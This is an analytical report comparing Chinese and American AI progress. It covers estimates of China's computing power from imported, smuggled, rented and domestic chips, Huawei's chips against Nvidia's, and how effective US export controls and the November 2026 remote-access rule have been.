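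Chinese state media enthusiastically reported October's record low. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3 percent figure without naming LiveBench or including the analyst's warning that such rankings shift. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, shorter than almost any independent estimate.

But China Daily also quoted Chinese experts on the country's weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models did worse at difficult reasoning and using tools. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental architecture. These admissions fit Beijing's policy, since the government wants to spend heavily on domestic chips and so has to acknowledge that it needs them.

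*最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article by the nationalist news site Guancha on the portal Phoenix (凤凰网), is more careful about the measurement. It names LiveBench, includes the analyst's warning and mentions that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Its national slant appears in how it treats the allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. Bloomberg referred to them as allegations, while Guancha called them groundless.

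Developers' claims vary more than the headlines suggest. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, which was more optimistic than CAISI's estimate of eight months but not a claim of parity. Alibaba said in July that a preview of Qwen3.8-Max was second only to Fable 5. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. Barry's later estimate from many hacking tests put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Both could be true, since a model can win on one benchmark and trail on most of the others.

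### The missile gap

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The original Sputnik moment led the United States to overestimate its rival's strength. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

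American spy satellites then photographed the Soviet launch sites. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now put the real number at about four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, so the gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had privately told reporters as much in February. The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

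The 1958 estimate covered what Soviet industry could build, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what the Soviets would have. People make a similar leap when they treat China's plans or electricity supply as evidence of finished models. The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile force, tended to favour the highest estimates, much as companies now favour the measurements that suit them. The policy that the bad information had helped to justify was not reversed when better information arrived.

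The comparison with the missile gap has limits. Analysts in 1958 had very little to examine, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. Chinese models are also demonstrably good, while most of the feared Soviet missiles never existed. Satellites could settle the missile dispute because everyone agreed on what to count. People who disagree about AI often have the same test results, and more observation can't settle whether they should count hacking skill, coding skill or the number of factories using the technology.

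## How much computing power can Chinese developers get?

In late 2026, Chinese developers had access to AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 5 million Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Chinese companies made some of these chips. They bought, smuggled or rented the rest, which were mostly Nvidia's.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips equal about 1.2 million H100s and make up about a fifth of the supply, which implies a total of nearly 6 million. Either figure could be far off.

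To add up different chips, analysts convert each one to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This measure works fairly well for training but can mislead for other work. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory may make it better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

The most detailed public breakdown comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the spring of 2026:

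| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Early sales, before Nvidia made special chips for China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | How to convert Huawei's chips into H100s |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Cloud companies do not disclose their Chinese customers |
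| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A colleague reached almost the same total in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need for their work. The two analysts worked separately, but the second acknowledges that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Chips bought legally

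Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its competitor AMD publish their sales. Before the first American export controls in October 2022, China bought A100s with the combined computing power of about 62,000 H100s. Nvidia then sold China two slightly weakened models, the A800 and H800, which added the equivalent of another 155,000 H100s. After Washington restricted those as well, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s.

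China legally imported very few AI chips in 2026. The US now permits sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. But American officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports to make companies buy Chinese chips, although a large number of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong.

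Legal chip imports could grow faster than any other source of computing power if the US and Chinese governments allowed them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about as much computing power as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

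Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and news reports about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Around half of these come from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

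The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Assuming the 282,000 were all real, the total would be about 350,000 if they represented 80 percent of the trade and 2.8 million if they represented 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible.

New cases can therefore change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. Customs records also point to a large trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

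There is less evidence for 2026. IFP attributes about a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, which would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may be of limited use in large clusters, because Nvidia won't repair them.

### Chips rented abroad

With remote access, a Chinese customer uses chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. Most known sites are in South-East Asia. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, have about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

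Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. According to figures in ServerNews, rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while the total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Rented chips would therefore account for more than two fifths of the growth. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and IFP expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of it in 2027.

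The estimate for 2026 looks sound, since it is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million. The forecast for 2027 is much less reliable. IFP published it while urging Washington to restrict these rentals, and since 19 November a new rule has required licences for all but small ones. Even before the rule, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese technology giants' overseas leasing only to double by 2029, whereas IFP forecast a near-tripling in one year. SemiAnalysis measured electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt, but that probably can't explain the whole difference.

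Renters may also use many of these chips for something other than frontier models. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. That company has a short-video platform and may use some of the chips to recommend videos.

In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel. This objection seems weak, since most traffic during training passes between chips at the same site. By November, ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models.

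### Chips made in China

Several companies contribute to a Chinese AI chip. Huawei designs the most important line, Ascend. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, prints the circuits that do the calculations. Other companies, above all CXMT, supply memory. A packaging company then joins the pieces into a finished chip.

Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which puts SMIC at a disadvantage. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects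 $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips.

But memory limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 forecast by SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend circuits and was on course for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

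AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and connecting them to the processor with thousands of tiny wires. Without it, the processor is idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

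Huawei has coped by using up old stock and designing around the shortage. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but not much memory traffic. Generating the answer takes more memory traffic because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

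The 910C is therefore not made entirely in China. Many 910Cs also contain processor circuits from TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says Huawei obtained about 3 million of these circuits through a front company.

All 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. IFP estimates China's output at 1 to 2 percent of all American production, which includes chips from companies other than Nvidia.

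The Korean stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028, even though CXMT will be making far more memory by then. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei got ten times as much HBM from smuggling as from Chinese makers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

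Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* is more optimistic, citing a 2,850 percent jump in Chinese chipmakers' profits in the first half of 2026. The jump shows strong demand, but companies can make large profits during a shortage. The same caution applies to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Chinese firms could win 90 percent of sales in China simply because Nvidia has left, even if they don't make enough chips to replace the ones Nvidia used to sell there.

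Huawei might still do better than Epoch AI expects, because it has moved the planned release of its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. But a new chip design doesn't help with the memory shortage.

### Huawei's chip against Nvidia's

Epoch AI compares Huawei's published specifications for the Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, with Nvidia's for the B300. The prices are Epoch AI's estimates.

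| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Data read from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Chips in one high-speed group | Up to 8,192 | 72 |
| Data each chip can send to its group per second | 1 terabyte | 0.9 terabytes |
| Price | About $20,000 | About $40,000 |

Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as many calculations as the other chip but has twice the memory speed. For each dollar, it provides 3.4 times as much raw calculation but about the same memory speed, which matters most for tasks such as writing long answers.

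These are theoretical peaks. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier. The sizes of the groups aren't directly comparable either, because any chip in Nvidia's group can communicate with any other at full speed, while data for a distant chip in Huawei's has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

### Making up the difference with more chips

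In 2025, RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. By ChinaTalk's figures, a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s and a 910C about 0.77. The newer Ascend 950 equals only about half an H100 in 8-bit calculations, because Huawei made the chip smaller so that fewer would be defective. Matching the same cluster would therefore take about 500,000 Ascend 950s.

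A developer with enough chips still has to make them work together as a cluster. In a large training run, each chip calculates a small part of the next adjustment to the model, and the chips must combine their results before continuing. A cluster with three times as many chips has more messages to send and more chips that can delay the rest. It also needs more cables, switches and electricity.

Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 26 minutes, and a cluster of 300,000 about every nine minutes. Engineers have to write code that saves the model's progress, works around the broken chip and restarts training, and they have to build it on Huawei's less mature software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but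 they could not complete a training run.

China probably has enough electricity to run its AI chips. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use no more than about a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity.

### Total compute and spending

Comparisons of the two countries' compute produce very different ratios, partly because analysts count different things:

- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.
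- ChinaTalk's April total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, was about an eighth of the world's compute.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one.
- IFP puts the American advantage in compute for training AI at about 16 to one.

Estimates of the chips Chinese companies own leave out the chips they rent. Estimates based on location count rented chips under the country where they are located, such as Malaysia. IFP's ratio is probably the most relevant to a race for the strongest model, though it depends on guesses about how companies divide their chips between training and other work.

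Official Chinese figures are hard to compare with any of these. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* quotes an official from a Chinese industry research centre who put the country's AI capacity at 2,592 exaflops, or 2.6 billion trillion operations per second, in September 2026. The precision of those operations is unknown, so the total can't be reliably converted into a number of chips. It would equal about 1.3 million H100s if the operations were 8-bit and 2.6 million if they were 16-bit.

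The gap in spending is also wide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected five American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. That is about seven and a half times the $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Chinese state plans to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, or about $59 billion a year, but the American companies would still be far ahead.

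Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price, and Chinese-made chips do fewer calculations per dollar. The shortage of memory limits how much spending more would help.

### One model or a whole industry

A country with a sixteenth of its rival's training compute can still produce a model that is only a few months behind, because a single training run uses a small part of a large country's chips. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it cannot make many units or test many new designs.

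Suppose training a frontier model takes 50,000 H100s for three months. A Chinese developer with 100,000 would have 50,000 left for everything else. An American developer with a million would have 950,000 left, 19 times as many. Both could train the model, but the American company could test far more ideas beforehand and serve far more customers afterwards.

China's chips are also spread across many companies. ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is roughly equal to what Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get first access to the best Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less, although they make some of China's strongest models.

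The shortage affects their customers. A few days after launching Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers while it added servers, Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports. A popular launch can overload any company, but a company with spare chips can fix the problem faster.

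Chinese chips are already useful for serving customers. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, says rented Nvidia clusters matter more for the long first stage of training a flagship model. Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely especially heavily on overseas data centres.

### Which chips trained which models

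Chinese developers used to be fairly open about their chips, as DeepSeek was with V3. For more recent models, most of the evidence comes from outsiders.

| Models | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Nvidia H800s | The developer |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends at first, then Nvidia chips | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, 2025 | Nvidia chips rented abroad | Press report in TechSpot |
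| Recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group | Nvidia Blackwells | Outside inference by Will DePue |
| Moonshot models | Restricted American chips in Thailand and elsewhere | Allegation; China's embassy calls it unfounded |
| DeepSeek V5, planned for 2027 | Mainly Ascend 950s | Press report of a plan |

DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found what ChinaTalk calls the "fingerprint" of Blackwell chips in six models from the four companies. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwells to China. Even if DePue is right, the fingerprint does not show where the chips were. Smuggling them into China would have broken American rules, but renting them in Malaysia was generally legal until November 2026.

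Reports that a model "runs on" Chinese chips cause similar confusion, because running a finished model is much easier than training one. Z.ai, for example, has adapted its models to Chinese chips, but that alone doesn't show which chips it used to train them. DeepSeek's V5 will be a better test of Huawei's hardware. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on Ascends, which Huawei's engineers couldn't get to work for training R2.

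## Have American export controls slowed Chinese developers?

American export controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with fewer and weaker chips than they would otherwise have bought. It is much less clear how much this has held back their models. Nobody can observe how good those models would be without the controls, and every set of rules so far has left Chinese companies another way to get American chips.

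### Four years of rules

| Date | Decision | What happened to the supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to send China advanced chips, chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts | Nvidia sells China the slightly weaker A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | The US restricts weaker chips too and covers more countries | Nvidia sells China the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | The US extends its rules on foreign-made goods and revises its controls on chips and chipmaking machines | H20 sales continue |
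| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for advanced chips worldwide | No change, because the US never enforces it |
| April 2025 | The US restricts the H20 | Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion of stock |
| July 2025 | The US promises licences for the H20 | Nvidia prepares to resume sales |
| December 2025 | The US permits H200 sales for a 25 percent fee | Few H200s reach China |
| 2026 | China in effect blocks H200 imports | Nvidia stops shipping them by November |
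| 16 November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to chips abroad | Data centres have 90 days to get licences |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls, said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". But *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Mondaq, 2023), a commentary by lawyers, interprets BIS's main concern by 2023 as keeping the American lead in AI. Controls that kept Nvidia chips out of weapons laboratories without affecting DeepSeek would achieve the military aim but not protect that lead.

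The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its 2022 export limit partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection in the H800 but left the chip's processing power almost unchanged. In 2023 BIS switched to performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese companies had been getting chips through third countries. In December 2024 BIS widened its authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024).

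With the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide supply of advanced AI chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence for exports to every country, but exempted 18 allies and partners. It capped exports to many other countries, and licences for the most sensitive ones were likely to be refused. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this "a great reversal of a wrong policy" in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025).

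BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). At the same time, it warned that a foreign company that trained models for Chinese customers could be put on a trade blacklist if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Policy on the H20 changed direction within three months. The April restriction gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its inventory or fill existing orders, and no other customers wanted a chip designed for China, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*. Beijing was the main obstacle to later sales of the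 far stronger H200. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains why Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider sends nothing to the user.

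The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China or about 20 other restricted places, or to their foreign subsidiaries. TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

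989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. Under the Diffusion Rule, a customer could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) without a licence.

A cluster of 758 chips, just under the limit, is still useful. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and 758 chips of similar speed could do that in about five months, compared with 57 days on DeepSeek's own cluster. But the smaller cluster would need more than 16 years for a training run that takes 50,000 H100s three months.

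A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job across several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres" that work as a single pool. It also counts indirect access, such as a non-Chinese company renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the chip supplier knew of a prohibited use.

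Operators, including American ones, also need a licence to start renting chips they already own to Chinese companies above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. Operators that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or videos, is exempt. The exemption could help ByteDance recommend videos but not train chatbots.

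A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports that include the product, quantity and final user, according to the National Law Review (2026). Approval is the default for the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

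The rule's effect depends on decisions that BIS has not yet made. BIS will consider data-centre licences case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained what it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no licence by the deadline. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will mainly provide information about who rents what computing capacity.

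The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the rule. BIS also announced that it could already restrict chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, some rentals that operators had thought legal were already violations, and BIS has asked the companies involved to report themselves.

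### Megaspeed and Nvidia

A day after releasing the rule, the US government published an account of a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that builds AI data centres in South-East Asia. The authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the joint statement on the Department of Justice's website (2026), the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over the investigation but announced no charges.

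The New York Times calculated from trade records that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). Those purchases do not show that any chips went to China.

Megaspeed denies illegal transfers. NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links* quotes a company statement saying that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected Megaspeed and found no evidence of violations. The Justice Department did not confirm that anyone had cleared the company. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell them advanced American technology.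 BIS cited a risk of diversion, but nobody has publicly established that diversion took place, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*.

US officials also allege that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, worked with China's Ministry of State Security to gather intelligence on Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the allegation, and she has not commented publicly. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

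Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. After hearing from senior American officials, Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November and said his return posed no national security risk. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted him, and the board has set up a committee to oversee export controls.

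The Megaspeed affair is weak evidence of how many chips reach China, but it shows how slowly the US can act. Roughly two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated warnings. The two departments point instead to the 17 defendants whom prosecutors have charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. Those charges are a sign that the US is enforcing its controls seriously, but also that smuggling is a serious problem.

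### The comparison nobody can make

To measure the effect of the controls, an analyst would have to compare the models Chinese companies have built with the hypothetical models they would have built if they could have bought any chip they wanted.

Benchmark results alone can't show how much export controls have slowed Chinese developers, because the results would be the same whether or not the controls caused the lag. Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one. The controls have added five months to the lag if it would otherwise have been two months, and nothing if it would have been seven months anyway.

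Comparing the periods before and after the controls began in October 2022 reveals little about their effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and changed how much companies in both countries invested in language models. The lag also depends on American progress. American developers have added chips rapidly since 2022, so Chinese developers who stayed seven months behind had to speed up too.

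Comparisons among Chinese companies suggest that a shortage of chips is not the only thing holding them back. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more Nvidia chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, yet the two smaller companies have often made better-known or stronger models. But the large companies also need chips for shopping, video and cloud services, and nobody outside them knows how many they give to their model teams.

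The controls also led Chinese engineers to work harder on efficiency, smugglers to set up businesses and Beijing to start steering customers away from Nvidia. An analyst estimating what would have happened without the controls has to remove all of these reactions too. It isn't clear whether to count Beijing's block on the H200 as an effect of the controls. Beijing chose to impose the block, which accounts for some of the present shortage, but it might not have done so if Washington had never cut off supplies.

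### Signs that the controls bind

Smuggled chips have sold for up to twice the normal price, which is good evidence that the controls restrict supply. Few people would pay that much, or risk prison, if they could legally buy enough chips of the same quality.

DeepSeek's founder said that chip bans troubled him more than money did, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. The founder may have exaggerated an obstacle that wasn't his fault. Turning away subscribers is stronger evidence of a chip shortage because Moonshot lost revenue by doing it, but the company could still have misjudged demand, as companies with plenty of chips sometimes do.

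Late releases are weaker evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.4 in November 2026, as it had with GLM-5.3, reportedly for safety reasons. These delays would be effects of the controls only if a lack of chips had made Z.ai finish training late or postpone a launch.

The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have had a clearer effect than those on chips, since SMIC's production is slow and wasteful. With free access to equipment, Chinese chipmakers would have wasted fewer chips and had a better chance of catching up with TSMC, though they might still have trailed it, as most of the world's chipmakers do.

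All this is evidence that Chinese developers have less computing power, which doesn't necessarily make their models worse. A company can cut all its other work before its main training run, so a shortage may barely affect its flagship model's benchmark scores.

### Signs that they fail or backfire

Chinese models have kept improving under every version of the rules, and their lag behind American models has shown no lasting increase. The controls have not stopped China from building models near the frontier, which was the most ambitious hope for them, but they could still have delayed Chinese developers by several months.

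Critics add that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, usually citing DeepSeek's V3. Scarcity may have sped up that work, but an efficient developer still gains from having more chips. Learning to do twice as much with each chip doubles its effective computing power, and having twice as many chips as well would quadruple it. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American companies can apply them to much larger clusters.

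Huang makes the more serious argument that the controls helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, he says Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years, and that the controls gave local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Huang isn't neutral, since Nvidia loses money when it can't sell to China, but the effect he describes is plausible. A Chinese company that fears losing its supplier has a reason to put up with Huawei's worse software and help improve it.

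The market-share figures are less persuasive than the mechanism. Nvidia's share fell partly because Washington barred it from selling its best products in China, which was the purpose of the policy. A 50 percent share for its competitors doesn't show that Chinese customers got as much computing power as they wanted. China had named high-end chips as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first broad controls. Beijing would therefore have supported Huawei even without the controls, though probably with less money and fewer willing customers.

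### Why early verdicts are unreliable

Export controls work slowly because chips last for years. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, mostly reflected the effects of the 2022 rules, which had allowed H800 sales, though some people treated the models as a test of the 2023 rules. Huawei's stockpile of Korean memory has similarly delayed the point at which the company has to rely on Chinese suppliers.

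The rule on remote access will also take time to have an effect. Operators have until February to get licences, and Chinese companies can keep training on rented chips until then. A model released in spring 2027 may have finished most of its training before the deadline. If Chinese models are still four to eight months behind American ones at that point, that will be weak evidence about whether the rule works.

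Because some chips get past the controls, both the successes and the failures of Chinese developers are hard to interpret. If they train good models on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, those models are evidence that the chips matter and that the controls did not keep them out. Supporters of the controls conclude that Washington should close the loopholes, but they can't excuse every disappointing result this way, because smuggling is a predictable response to a ban. The US government took two years to blacklist one company, so a control that works only with perfect enforcement isn't much use to it.

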